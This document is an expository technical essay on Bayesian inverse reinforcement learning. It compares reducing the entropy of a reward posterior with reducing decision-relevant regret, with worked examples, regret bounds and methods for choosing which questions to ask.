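# Narrowing a Reward Posterior versus Narrowing What It Implies for Decisions

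## What it means to be uncertain about a reward function

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each step an agent takes, and reinforcement learning is the study of agents (programs, robots) that learn to collect as much of this reward as they can. The rule is easy to write down for a board game but hard for driving, and since the late 1990s researchers have looked for ways to infer the reward from what people do, or from which of two outcomes they prefer. This evidence rarely singles out one reward function. The learner can instead hold a probability distribution over many of them, which is called the reward posterior once it has been updated on the data. More data usually narrow the posterior. But a learner can become more certain about the reward without making better decisions, and it can also work out what to do while still very uncertain about the reward.

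### States, policies and values

The usual setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a transition distribution $T(s' \mid s,a)$ (the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$), a discount factor $\gamma$ and a reward function $R(s,a,s')$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

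A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Its value under reward $R$, starting from $s$, is the discounted sum of rewards that it collects on average:

$$V^{\pi}_R(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\pi\Big]$$

With $\gamma$ below 1, a reward far in the future counts for less than the same reward now. An optimal policy achieves the highest attainable value, $V^*_R(s)$, from every state $s$. $Q^*_R(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on.

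A robot starts in the bottom left cell of a grid with two rows and three columns. Its charging station is in the bottom right cell, and the cell between them is mud. The robot gets a reward of 10 for reaching the station, which ends the episode, $-m$ for entering the mud, and 0 for every other step. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. The direct route through the mud takes two steps and has value $0.9 \times 10 - m = 9 - m$. The detour through the top row takes four steps and has value $0.9^3 \times 10 = 7.29$. So the direct route is optimal when $m$ is below 1.71, and the detour is optimal when $m$ is above that.

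### Working backwards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning reverses this calculation. It starts with an MDP without its reward and a record of behaviour, and tries to recover the reward. Suppose the robot's owner steers it up and around the mud. If the owner acts optimally, $m$ exceeds 1.71, but the demonstration doesn't show whether $m$ is 2 or 200.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the term degeneracy for this problem, in which the observed policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions. In the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Oh uses their paper to derive a simple description of this set for rewards that depend only on the state. A policy is optimal exactly if, in every state, no other action leads to a next state with a higher average value than the policy's action does, with values computed under that same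 policy. For a fixed policy, value is a linear function of the reward, so these conditions are linear inequalities in $R$, and their solutions form a cone. The cone contains every positive multiple of any solution and the sum of any two solutions. It also contains the all-zero reward, under which every policy is optimal.

Ng and Russell's remedy was to use a heuristic to pick the reward that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from its competitors. The choice therefore comes from the heuristic, not the data. More data of the same kind doesn't necessarily help, because several reward functions can explain the behaviour equally well even in the limit of many demonstrations, as Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

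### The Bayesian formulation

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed to keep all the candidates and weight them. Their motivating example is a four-state loop in which an expert keeps returning to a state that leads on, at random, to itself or to either of two others. The expert may value any one of the three, and the behaviour fits each story. Bayes' theorem turns a prior $P(R)$ and a model of how the expert acts into a posterior over rewards given demonstrations $D$:

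$$P(R\mid D)=\frac{P(D\mid R)\,P(R)}{P(D)}$$

The prior encodes what the learner assumes about the reward beforehand. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when the learner knows nothing about the reward, a Gaussian or Laplacian prior when most states probably have negligible reward, and a Beta distribution when a few goal states probably have a large reward.

The likelihood $P(D\mid R)$ does most of the work. The standard choice is the Boltzmann-rational model, on which a person chooses better options with exponentially higher probability:

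$$P(D\mid R)=\prod_{(s,a)\in D}\frac{\exp(\beta Q^*_R(s,a))}{\sum_b \exp(\beta Q^*_R(s,b))}$$

The parameter $\beta$ sets how sharp the person's choices are. At $\beta = 0$ they are random, and as $\beta$ grows they approach perfect optimality. The product over state-action pairs rests on an assumption that the expert's policy does not change over time. (Ramachandran and Amir wrote the denominator as a bare normalising constant. The version above, with the sum over actions spelled out, is the one that Brown and Niekum (2017) use in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and the difference matters because the sum itself depends on $R$.)

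Ramachandran and Amir chose the exponential form because it fits their assumptions and is easy to work with. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a better reason. Among all distributions over choices whose expected reward falls short of the best by a set amount, the Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy, so choosing it assumes as little as possible beyond that shortfall. Most work takes $\beta$ as known, but Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, put a prior on it and infer it along with the reward.

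In the grid, suppose the learner considers three possible penalties for the mud, $m = 0$, $3$ and $6$, each with prior probability one third, and let $\beta = 1$. It sees one action, the owner's first move up. The model gives that move a probability of 15% if $m = 0$, 78% if $m = 3$ and 99% if $m = 6$. After normalising, the posterior is 8%, 41% and 51%. The observation makes harmless mud unlikely but barely distinguishes the other two hypotheses. Their probabilities differ only because, under the model, an owner who minds the mud less is slightly more likely to make a mistake.

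The same recipe covers preferences. If a person sees two trajectories $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ and picks the first, Jeon and colleagues write the likelihood as

$$P(\xi_1 \text{ preferred}\mid R)=\frac{\exp(\beta R(\xi_1))}{\exp(\beta R(\xi_1))+\exp(\beta R(\xi_2))}$$

where $R(\xi)$ is the total reward along a trajectory, discounted if the setting calls for it. A demonstration is then a choice among all the trajectories that the person could have produced, and a comparison is a choice between two. For a perfectly rational person and a reward that is a weighted sum of features, each comparison slices the space of weights with a plane and discards one side. In the grid, asking the owner to compare the two routes gives the same numbers as watching the first move, because only two moves are open at the start and each begins one of the routes.

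For all but small problems, no formula gives the posterior, so Ramachandran and Amir sample from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each region of reward space in proportion to its posterior probability. The value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward, so the policy with the highest expected value is the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward. This is the usual apprentice policy, the one the learner would follow given its current posterior. In the grid, the mean cost of the mud is 4.3, well above 1.71, so the apprentice takes the detour.

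### Entropy and regret

Two quantities recur throughout the literature on how much such a learner has left to learn. Shannon entropy measures how spread out a discrete distribution is:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one candidate has all the probability and highest when all candidates are equally likely. For the three mud costs, it falls from 1.58 bits before the demonstration to 1.31 bits after it. Entropy depends only on the probabilities, so if the third candidate were $m = 600$ instead of $m = 6$, a posterior of 8%, 41% and 51% would still have an entropy of 1.31 bits.

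When rewards vary continuously, as they usually do, the sum becomes an integral, the differential entropy $h=-\int p(r)\log_2 p(r)\,dr$. A uniform distribution for $m$ between 0 and 6 has a differential entropy of 2.58 bits, and one between 0 and 0.5 has −1 bit, so zero no longer means certainty. Differential entropy also depends on the units. Expressing $m$ in hundredths adds 6.64 bits without changing what the learner knows. A fall in differential entropy is therefore informative only when the units stay fixed, and its level is not informative on its own.

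Regret measures loss instead of spread. Under a given reward $R$ it is the value that an agent gives up by following $\pi$ instead of the best policy:

$$\text{regret}(\pi,R)=V^*_R-V^{\pi}_R$$

Ramachandran and Amir call regret "policy loss", and Brown and Niekum, who average it over starting states, call it "expected value difference". The detour has a regret of 1.71 if the mud is harmless and zero if $m$ is 3 or 6. The direct route has a regret of zero if the mud is harmless, 1.29 if $m$ is 3 and 4.29 if $m$ is 6. Since the learner does not know which reward is true, regret is a random variable to the learner, and the reward posterior determines its distribution. The detour's expected regret over the three candidate rewards is 0.57 before the demonstration and 0.14 after it.

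### Differences between rewards that leave the best policy alone

Some of the spread in a reward posterior is between reward functions that have the same optimal policies in every environment. The simplest case is positive scaling. Multiplying every reward by the same $\lambda > 0$ multiplies every policy's value by $\lambda$, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Regret is also multiplied by $\lambda$. Brown and Niekum note that rescaling can therefore make a suboptimal policy's regret arbitrarily large or small, and they fix the scale by requiring the absolute values of the reward weights to sum to 1.

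Potential shaping, a less obvious case, adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward of each transition, where the potential $\Phi$ is any function of the state. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, credits it to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), who wanted to give a learning agent hints without changing what it eventually learns to do. In the discounted sum along a trajectory, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$ after $T$ steps. The first term vanishes as $T$ grows, and the second depends only on the starting state, which no policy can influence, so every policy's return changes by the same amount.

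We can check this by hand with two states, $A$ and $B$. In each state the agent can stay or move to the other, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The reward is 1 for staying in $A$, 2 for staying in $B$, and 0 for moving. The table gives these rewards, the same rewards doubled, and the original rewards shaped with $\Phi(A)=10$ and $\Phi(B)=0$.

| Action | Reward | $Q^*$ | Doubled reward | $Q^*$ | Shaped reward | $Q^*$ |
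|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 1 | 17.2 | 2 | 34.4 | 0 | 7.2 |
| Move from A to B | 0 | 18 | 0 | 36 | −10 | 8 |
| Stay in B | 2 | 20 | 4 | 40 | 2 | 20 |
| Move from B to A | 0 | 16.2 | 0 | 32.4 | 9 | 16.2 |

In all three versions, the best plan is to move from $A$ to $B$ and stay there, even though the shaped reward looks like a different task, with a penalty of 10 for leaving $A$ and a reward of 9 for returning to it. Shaping lowers both $Q^*$ values in state $A$ by exactly $\Phi(A)=10$, so the gap between the two actions stays at 0.8.

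The Boltzmann likelihood of an action depends only on differences between $Q^*$ values in the same state, where that constant gap cancels. A reward and its shaped version therefore give every demonstration the same probability, and no number of demonstrations in that environment will change their relative odds from the prior. Demonstrations do carry information about scale. With $\beta = 1$, an agent in $A$ moves with probability 0.69 under the original reward and 0.83 under the doubled one. But the likelihood contains only the product of $\beta$ and $Q^*$, so doubling the reward while halving $\beta$ leaves it unchanged. The learner's inference about scale is therefore only as accurate as its assumption about $\beta$, which represents how careful the person is.

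Gleave and colleagues treat two rewards as equivalent if positive scaling, potential shaping, or both can turn one into the other. Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities and starting states. They also report the converse from the 1999 paper, that if an added term is not potential shaping, then for some reward and some transition probabilities, adding it leaves none of the original optimal policies optimal.

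### Two kinds of contraction and four positions

Reward-space contraction is narrowing of the posterior measured on the reward or its parameters, such as the fall from 1.58 to 1.31 bits in the grid. Decision-relevant contraction is narrowing measured by what the remaining rewards imply for action, such as the fall in the detour's expected regret from 0.57 to 0.14. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir had already evaluated their method on both rewards and decisions, using the distance between the inferred and true rewards and the policy loss. It did better than Ng and Russell's algorithm on both measures, so their experiments gave no reason to prefer one measure over the other.

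Later work does give reasons, and it takes four positions on what to measure. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) hold that entropy over rewards is the right target when the goal is to learn the reward itself, as in research on what motivates mice in a maze. Gleave and colleagues measure the distance between reward functions after removing differences due to scaling and shaping. Brown and Niekum propose bounding a high quantile (the value-at-risk) of the posterior distribution of regret for the policy the agent will follow. The fourth position is that neither kind of narrowing shows the reward to be right, because a posterior can tighten around a false reward when the learner has the wrong model of the person. For instance, the learner may misjudge which options the person was choosing among, as Jeon and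 colleagues warn.

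## How reward uncertainty and decision uncertainty come apart

In the mud grid, one demonstration lowered both the entropy of the reward posterior and the expected regret of the detour. The two don't always move together, so it matters which one a learner tracks. The three cases below show this. In each, the learner chooses once between two options, so discounting and transition probabilities play no part. Entropies from here on are in nats, which use natural logarithms instead of base 2 (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

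### Three one-step decisions

Case A has a wide posterior and an easy decision. The value of action $a$ is uniformly distributed between 5 and 105, and action $b$ is worth 0. The posterior has a differential entropy of $\ln 100 = 4.6$ nats, but $a$ beats $b$ by at least 5 under every reward in it, so the learner takes $a$ and has no regret. Suppose the learner then asks many questions and finds that $a$ is worth between 62 and 63. The entropy falls to zero, and the learner still takes $a$. Bajgar and colleagues describe the same situation in sequential tasks. If a learner knows that one action in a state has a lower return than another, it may not need more data about their rewards to choose well in that state.

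In case B the posterior is narrow but doesn't settle which option is better. A parameter $\theta$ is uniformly distributed between −0.01 and 0.01. An irreversible action gives a reward of $10{,}000\,\theta$, and doing nothing gives 0. The entropy is $\ln 0.02 = -3.9$ nats, which is 8.5 nats below case A. But the action's reward can be anywhere from −100 to 100. It is equally likely to be better or worse than doing nothing, and its expected reward is zero. Someone who knew $\theta$ would act only when it was positive, which is half the time, and would then receive 50 on average. Perfect information is therefore worth 25, which is also the learner's expected loss from choosing either option without it.

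Case C has only two candidate rewards. With probability 0.95, acting gains 1, and with probability 0.05 it loses 1,000. Doing nothing again pays 0. The entropy is

$$-0.95\ln 0.95-0.05\ln 0.05=0.20 \text{ nats},$$

compared with 0.69 nats for a fair coin. Acting has an expected value of $0.95 - 50 = -49.05$, so the learner should do nothing, even though acting is probably the better choice. A learner that adopted the most probable reward and planned as if it were true would act, and its expected regret would be 50 (though the 0.95 value-at-risk of that regret is zero). Doing nothing has an expected regret of only 0.95.

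| Case | Entropy (nats) | Expected value of acting | Best choice | Expected regret of the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.6 | 55 (action $a$) | $a$ | 0 |
| B | −3.9 | 0 | either | 25 |
| C | 0.20 | −49.05 | do nothing | 0.95 |

### Whether the mismatch is only a matter of units

Case B looks a little contrived, since it multiplies a small number by a large one. If we measure $\theta$ in units of 1/10,000, the same posterior runs from −100 to 100, and its entropy rises by $\ln 10{,}000 = 9.2$ nats to 5.3 nats, which is higher than case A's. The two cases then rank in the same order by entropy and by regret.

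This objection is right that the figure of −3.9 means nothing without its unit. But even when every reward is measured in units of payoff, entropy can be high when the decision is easy and low when it is hard. If action $a$ in case A could be worth anything from 5 to 1,005, the entropy would rise to 6.9 nats, well above case B, and regret would still be zero. Now suppose the learner knows that acting pays either −100 or 100, give or take 0.0005, with even odds. The posterior consists of two spikes with a combined width of 0.002, and its entropy is −6.2 nats. As the spikes narrow, the entropy falls without limit, but perfect information is still worth 50.

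The problem of units doesn't arise in case C, because its posterior is discrete and the entropy depends only on the probabilities. We can make case A discrete too, by letting $a$ take any whole-number value from 6 to 105 with equal probability. It still has an entropy of $\ln 100 = 4.6$ nats and zero regret. Case C has much less entropy, 0.20 nats, but the learner's expected regret is 0.95 if it chooses well and 50 if it acts on the most probable reward alone.

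### Regret as the value of perfect information

These cases fit a general theory from DeGroot's *Uncertainty, Information, and Sequential Experiments* (1962). The theory assigns each probability distribution a non-negative number as its uncertainty, and defines the information in an experiment as the expected reduction in that number. Entropy is one possible choice. DeGroot thought the choice should normally depend on how the experimenter would use the knowledge. Where the available actions and their losses are known, he thought the losses would presumably determine it.

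For a learner that has to choose a policy, the relevant loss is regret. Let $p$ be the reward posterior. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is what the learner would gain on average if someone told it the true reward before it chose:

$$\text{EVPI}(p)=\mathbb{E}_{R\sim p}\Big[\max_\pi V^\pi_R\Big]-\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{R\sim p}\big[V^\pi_R\big]$$

The maximum inside the first term is $V^*_R$. If $\hat\pi$ is the policy that attains the maximum in the second term, the difference becomes

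$$\text{EVPI}(p)=\mathbb{E}_{R\sim p}\big[V^*_R-V^{\hat\pi}_R\big]=\mathbb{E}_{R\sim p}\big[\text{regret}(\hat\pi,R)\big].$$

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) thus equals the expected regret of the best policy for the posterior, but this holds only for that policy. In case C, EVPI is 0.95, but a learner that acts has an expected regret of 50. The extra 49.05 comes from choosing badly given what the learner already knows, so the learner could avoid that loss without more data.

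### Entropy as the cost of uncertainty in a forecasting contest

Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, show that a measure of uncertainty corresponds to the value of perfect information in some decision problem if and only if it is concave in the probabilities and zero when the person is certain. A great many measures meet these conditions. Concavity implies that evidence never raises the measure on average. In robotics, Lauri, Atanasov and colleagues (2016), in *Myopic Policy Bounds for Information Acquisition POMDPs*, define an uncertainty function as any non-negative concave function of belief. Their examples include Shannon entropy, a generalisation called Rényi entropy, and the probability of error when choosing between hypotheses.

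Each of these measures corresponds to a different decision. The probability of error corresponds to a guessing game in which the learner earns 1 for naming the true reward and 0 otherwise. *Changes in Utility as Information* notes that the best guess in that game is the most probable candidate. The same rule fails in case C, where a wrong guess loses a thousand times what a correct one earns.

Entropy belongs to a forecasting contest. The learner announces a probability $q_i$ for each candidate reward and then earns $\ln q_i$, where $i$ is the true one. Statisticians call this the logarithmic scoring rule. The learner does best on average by announcing its actual posterior, which earns it $\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$. If it knew the truth it would announce a probability of 1 and earn $\ln 1 = 0$. The gap between the two is

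$$0-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i=H(p).$$

Entropy is the Bayes risk under logarithmic scoring, meaning the lowest expected loss the learner can achieve given its posterior. In case C, a learner that reports its posterior loses 0.05 nats if acting turns out to be good and 3.0 nats if it turns out bad, for an expected loss of 0.20 nats. This calculation doesn't include the losses from acting.

Frankel and Kamenica also report that entropy is not the cost of uncertainty in any decision problem with finite payoffs. The logarithmic score must be able to reach minus infinity, which a forecaster receives for giving the truth a probability of zero. In an MDP with bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1, every policy has a finite value, so expected regret cannot equal the entropy of the reward posterior at every belief.

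The economist Jacob Marschak had objected to entropy as a measure of benefit decades earlier, in *Entropy, Economics, Physics* (1974). Entropy gives the shortest average length, in the limit, of a code for storing or sending a sequence of messages. Marschak argued that this length is unrelated to what the user gains from the messages, which depends on the benefit of each action in each state. The gain is concave in the probabilities but not necessarily symmetric, whereas entropy is always symmetric. Swapping the probabilities in case C, so that acting gains 1 with probability 0.05 and loses 1,000 with probability 0.95, leaves the entropy at 0.20 nats but lowers EVPI from 0.95 to 0.05, because there is now little chance that doing nothing is a mistake.

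The asymmetry also affects what happens as evidence comes in. For a choice between two actions with two possible states, Frankel and Kamenica derive a triangular cost of uncertainty. It rises in a straight line to the probability at which the person is indifferent between the actions, and falls in a straight line after that. Entropy always peaks at 50%, but in case C the learner is indifferent only when the probability that acting is safe reaches 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. Imagine that this probability climbs from 50% to 99.9% as reassuring evidence accumulates. Entropy falls from 0.69 nats to 0.008, while the expected regret of doing nothing, which is still the best choice, doubles from 0.5 to 1. By the entropy measure the learner has almost finished, yet perfect information has never been worth more to it. (This doesn't contradict concavity, because evidence lowers EVPI only on average,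 and this is one particular run of evidence.)

Frankel and Kamenica show that, with two possible states, entropy is a weighted total of these triangles, one for every indifference point $r$ between 0 and 1, with weight $1/(r(1-r))$. If a learner knows which decision it will face, only one of the triangles matters. A learner that doesn't know might reasonably want some total of this kind, but entropy's weights grow so fast near 0 and 1 that their sum is infinite, so they can't be probabilities of facing each decision.

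### What a given amount of evidence is worth

DeGroot defines the information in an observation as the expected reduction in uncertainty, so each measure of uncertainty has a corresponding measure of information. Entropy gives what is usually called information gain, while the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) gives the observation's value to the decision. These two quantities can differ greatly for the same observation.

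Washburn's *Bits, Bangs, or Bucks?* gives an example from military operations research. A commander must decide whether to fire at a tank that is an enemy's with probability 0.9 and friendly with probability 0.1. Its serial number is equally likely to be odd or even, whichever side it belongs to. Learning whether the number is odd yields 1 bit and learning whose tank it is yields 0.469 bits, but only whose tank it is matters to the decision. Parameters of a reward function can also differ in how much they matter to decisions. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, point out that information gain weights a parameter that affects only a few trajectories the same as one that affects most of them.

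The serial number is an extreme case because knowing it is worth nothing. *Value of Information Lotteries* (Howard, 1967) gives an example in which both unknowns matter. A company is bidding for a contract. Its own cost is uniform between 0 and 1, the lowest rival bid is uniform between 0 and 2, and the company wins if it bids below the rival. Without further information, its best bid is 1.25, which gives an expected profit of 27/96. Knowing its cost exactly would add only 1/96, while knowing the rival bid would add 27/96. Knowing the rival bid is therefore worth 27 times as much, although locating either unknown to the nearest hundredth takes a similar amount of information, about 4.6 nats for the cost and 5.3 for the rival bid.

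Knowing both quantities is worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of their separate values, whereas the entropies of independent quantities add up exactly. Marschak noted that this additivity is specific to entropy and matters only for the length of messages. A learner that adds up information gain over a reward's parameters therefore gets a correct total in nats, but it cannot convert that total into regret at a fixed rate.

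*Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) shows how widely the value of a given amount of information can vary with the experiment that supplies it. If we always choose the experiment that suits the decision best, the first small amount of information is worth something in any non-trivial decision problem, but if we choose the one that suits it worst, that amount is almost always worth nothing at the margin.

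Even so, entropy and regret often fall together in practice, and David Blackwell's work on comparing experiments helps explain why. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, an online economics lecture, explains the result. If we can reproduce one experiment's output by adding random noise to another's, the less noisy experiment is at least as good for every decision problem, and it lowers every concave measure of uncertainty by at least as much on average. Discarding half of a set of demonstrations is one way of adding noise, so the full set is never worse in expectation by either measure. The measures can disagree when the learner has to choose between two kinds of evidence and neither is a degraded copy of the other, as with the tank's serial number and its side.

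### When a narrower posterior does guarantee low regret

Entropy is a poor guide to regret because it doesn't depend on how far apart the candidate rewards are. If we measure that distance directly, we do get a guarantee. Let $R$ be the true reward, let $R'$ be the reward that the learner plans with, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest gap between them on any transition:

$$\varepsilon=\|R-R'\|_\infty=\max_{s,a,s'}|R(s,a,s')-R'(s,a,s')|$$

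A fixed policy $\pi$ produces the same trajectories under either reward, and the two rewards differ by at most $\varepsilon$ at each step. Its two discounted values therefore differ by at most $\varepsilon+\gamma\varepsilon+\gamma^2\varepsilon+\dots=\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026) proves the same bound for the gap between the optimal values of a reward and its approximation.

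Now let $\pi^*$ be optimal for $R$ and $\pi'$ optimal for $R'$. The regret of following $\pi'$ when $R$ is true splits into three parts:

$$V^{\pi^*}_R-V^{\pi'}_R=\big(V^{\pi^*}_R-V^{\pi^*}_{R'}\big)+\big(V^{\pi^*}_{R'}-V^{\pi'}_{R'}\big)+\big(V^{\pi'}_{R'}-V^{\pi'}_R\big)$$

The first and third parts each compare the values of one policy under the two rewards, so neither exceeds $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The middle part is zero or negative, because no policy beats $\pi'$ under $R'$. Adding them gives

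$$\text{regret}(\pi',R)\le\frac{2\,\|R-R'\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

The constant in this bound cannot be made smaller. Suppose there is a single state with two actions, $R'$ gives 0 for both, and $R$ gives $\varepsilon$ for one and $-\varepsilon$ for the other. A learner that breaks the tie the wrong way loses $2\varepsilon$ at every step, so its total discounted regret is $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which equals the bound. With $\gamma = 0.99$, regret can reach 200 times the largest error in the reward.

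A better-known inequality starts from errors in values instead of rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) proves Singh and Yee's 1994 result that an agent acting greedily on a value function with errors of up to $\varepsilon$ loses at most $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The proof assumes that the agent ranks its actions using the correct immediate reward, which a reward learner doesn't have. Going through values also gives a weaker bound, because a reward error can grow by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the value function, and the inequality then applies that factor again. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the resulting bound on regret is 180 times the reward error, compared with 20 times for the direct bound.

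The direct bound holds for every reward in the posterior, so we can average it over the posterior. The expected regret of $\pi'$ is at most $2/(1-\gamma)$ times the expected largest difference between the reward and $R'$. If that expected difference shrinks to zero, so does the expected regret. A small error in the parameters that generate the reward is not enough, because it can still produce a large error in the reward. In case B, $\theta$ is never more than 0.01 from its mean, but the payoff can be 100 from its mean.

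This kind of contraction is sufficient for low regret but not necessary. In case A, a learner that plans with the mean value of 55 may be wrong by up to 50, so the bound on its regret is 100 ($\gamma$ is zero because there is only one step), but its actual regret is zero. The gap is even wider with potential shaping. In the previous section's two-state example, the original and shaped rewards differ by up to 10 on a transition, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the bound is 200. The actual regret is zero because both rewards have the same optimal policy.

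Low entropy does not guarantee low expected regret on its own. Suppose acting gains 100 with probability 0.999 and loses a million with probability 0.001. The entropy is only 0.008 nats, but the best choice is to do nothing, and its expected regret is 99.9. Scaling up both payoffs would raise that regret without changing the entropy.

If the set of candidate rewards is finite and regret can never exceed $D$, entropy does limit expected regret. Entropy $H$ is the average of $-\ln p_i$, which cannot be lower than the smallest of those values, so the most probable reward has a probability of at least $e^{-H}$. A learner that plans for that reward has no regret if it is true and at most $D$ if it isn't, so its expected regret is at most $(1-e^{-H})D$. For case C, with $D = 1{,}000$, this limit is 180, while the actual expected regret of acting is 50. Lowering the limit to 1 would require an entropy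 of about 0.001 nats.

With continuous rewards, low entropy doesn't guarantee low expected regret, even when the stakes are limited. In the two-spike example, no choice can lose much more than 100, but the entropy can fall without limit while the expected regret stays at 50.

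## The case for narrowing the reward itself

Many researchers design their learners to lower the entropy of the reward posterior, regardless of how anyone will later use the reward. They have better reasons for this than the previous section's examples might suggest. The quantity they maximise also avoids one of entropy's faults, its dependence on units.

### Information gain about the reward

Let $r$ be the unknown reward and $D$ the answer or demonstration that the learner is about to receive. The information gain about the reward, also called the mutual information between $D$ and $r$, is the expected fall in entropy:

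$$I(D;r)=H(r)-\mathbb{E}_D\big[H(r\mid D)\big]$$

$H(r)$ is the same whichever question the learner asks, so the question with the highest information gain also leaves the lowest expected entropy. Bajgar and colleagues note that this question also maximises the expected log probability that the learner gives the true reward afterwards. That log probability is the learner's score in the previous section's forecasting contest.

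Mutual information is symmetric, so we can swap the reward and the data:

$$I(D;r)=H(D)-\mathbb{E}_r\big[H(D\mid r)\big]$$

In this form, the information gain is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will do, minus the part due to the person's own randomness. The two forms agree on the mud grid. Before the owner moves, the entropy over the three mud costs is 1.10 nats. The learner expects a move up with probability 64%, which would leave 0.91 nats, and a move into the mud with probability 36%, which would leave 0.57. The average is 0.79, so the information gain is 0.31 nats. Calculated from the move instead, the learner's uncertainty is 0.65 nats and the owner's randomness averages 0.34, so the gain is again 0.31.

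Information gain doesn't depend on the units of the reward. A change of units shifts the entropy before and after the demonstration by the same amount, so the difference stays the same. Any other one-to-one relabelling of the parameters also leaves information gain unchanged.

### Estimating it from posterior samples

The second form is also the easier one to compute, because a question may have only two possible answers while the reward has dozens of parameters. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, apply it to a robot that shows a person a set $Q$ of trajectories and asks which is best. The reward is a weighted sum of features with weights $\omega$. Given $M$ samples $\omega_1,\dots,\omega_M$ from the posterior, their estimate (in nats) is

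$$\hat I(Q)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{q\in Q}\sum_{i=1}^{M}P(q\mid Q,\omega_i)\,\ln\frac{M\,P(q\mid Q,\omega_i)}{\sum_{j}P(q\mid Q,\omega_j)}.$$

The fraction compares the probability of answer $q$ under one sampled reward with its average probability over all the samples. If every sample gives the answer the same probability, the logarithm is zero and the learner gains nothing by asking.

Bıyık and colleagues compare information gain with volume removal, a popular rule that picks the question expected to eliminate the most probability from the prior. They prove that showing the person two identical trajectories achieves the best possible score under volume removal, although the answer is useless. Even when the options differ, volume removal may select a question that few people could answer, such as whether the robot should move at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. Information gain penalises such questions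 because it subtracts the randomness in the person's answer.

In four simulated tasks with 100 random reward functions, the sampled weights aligned with the true ones faster under information gain than under volume removal. Bıyık and colleagues also recruited 15 people for two simulated tasks and 12 for a physical robot. Participants found the information-gain questions easier, and in the two simulated tasks they preferred the resulting behaviour. This is good evidence for information gain over volume removal, but both rules measure narrowing in reward space, so we can't learn from this comparison whether that is the right place to measure it.

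For demonstrations, Bajgar and colleagues define Reward-EIG (EIG stands for expected information gain) as the information gain from a trajectory $\tau$ that starts in a chosen state $s_0$:

$$I(\tau;r\mid s_0,D_n)=\mathbb{E}_{r\mid D_n}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\mid r,s_0}\big[\ln p(\tau\mid r,s_0)-\ln p(\tau\mid s_0,D_n)\big]$$

In *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024) use simulation to estimate how much a new demonstration is expected to reveal about the reward, given the demonstrations so far, $D_n$. They draw rewards from the posterior, simulate the trajectories that a Boltzmann-rational expert would produce under each, and compare each trajectory's probability under the reward that produced it with its average probability under all the sampled rewards. Transition probabilities appear in both terms and cancel. Concentrating the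 simulations on the most promising starting states gave the same results with about half the computation.

Choosing one question at a time isn't optimal in general, but Bıyık and colleagues show that a greedy sequence about three times as long as the best possible one provides at least 95% as much information. Their stopping rule assigns each question a penalty and stops when no question's information gain exceeds its penalty. Someone has to set the penalties, which means deciding how much information makes a question worth asking. In simulation, they set them so that the robot would stop when its estimate of the weights levelled off, which they could detect only because they knew the true weights.

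### Reasons to want the reward

Some researchers study the reward itself. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, propose their method for tasks such as navigating a maze, where the animal's reward function is unknown. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025) adds rewards that switch over time and depend on what the animal has already done. A biologist studying these rewards isn't training an apprentice policy, so there is no regret to bound.

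*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) checks an inferred reward against dopamine measurements in mice. It infers the reward from the animals' movements as they explore an arena with no explicit rewards, and the average of that reward correlates at about 0.3 with dopamine levels in the dorsolateral striatum. The correlation is modest (about 9% of the variance), but it is a kind of evidence a narrow posterior can't provide, because the dopamine measurements weren't used to infer the reward.

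A reward is also useful when the environment changes. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) appeal to the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people change their decision rules when government policy changes, so a model fitted to their old behaviour will mispredict the new. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) give the example of a Tobin tax, a small tax on financial trades. To predict its effect, an economist needs to know what investors want, because they chose their current behaviour without the tax.

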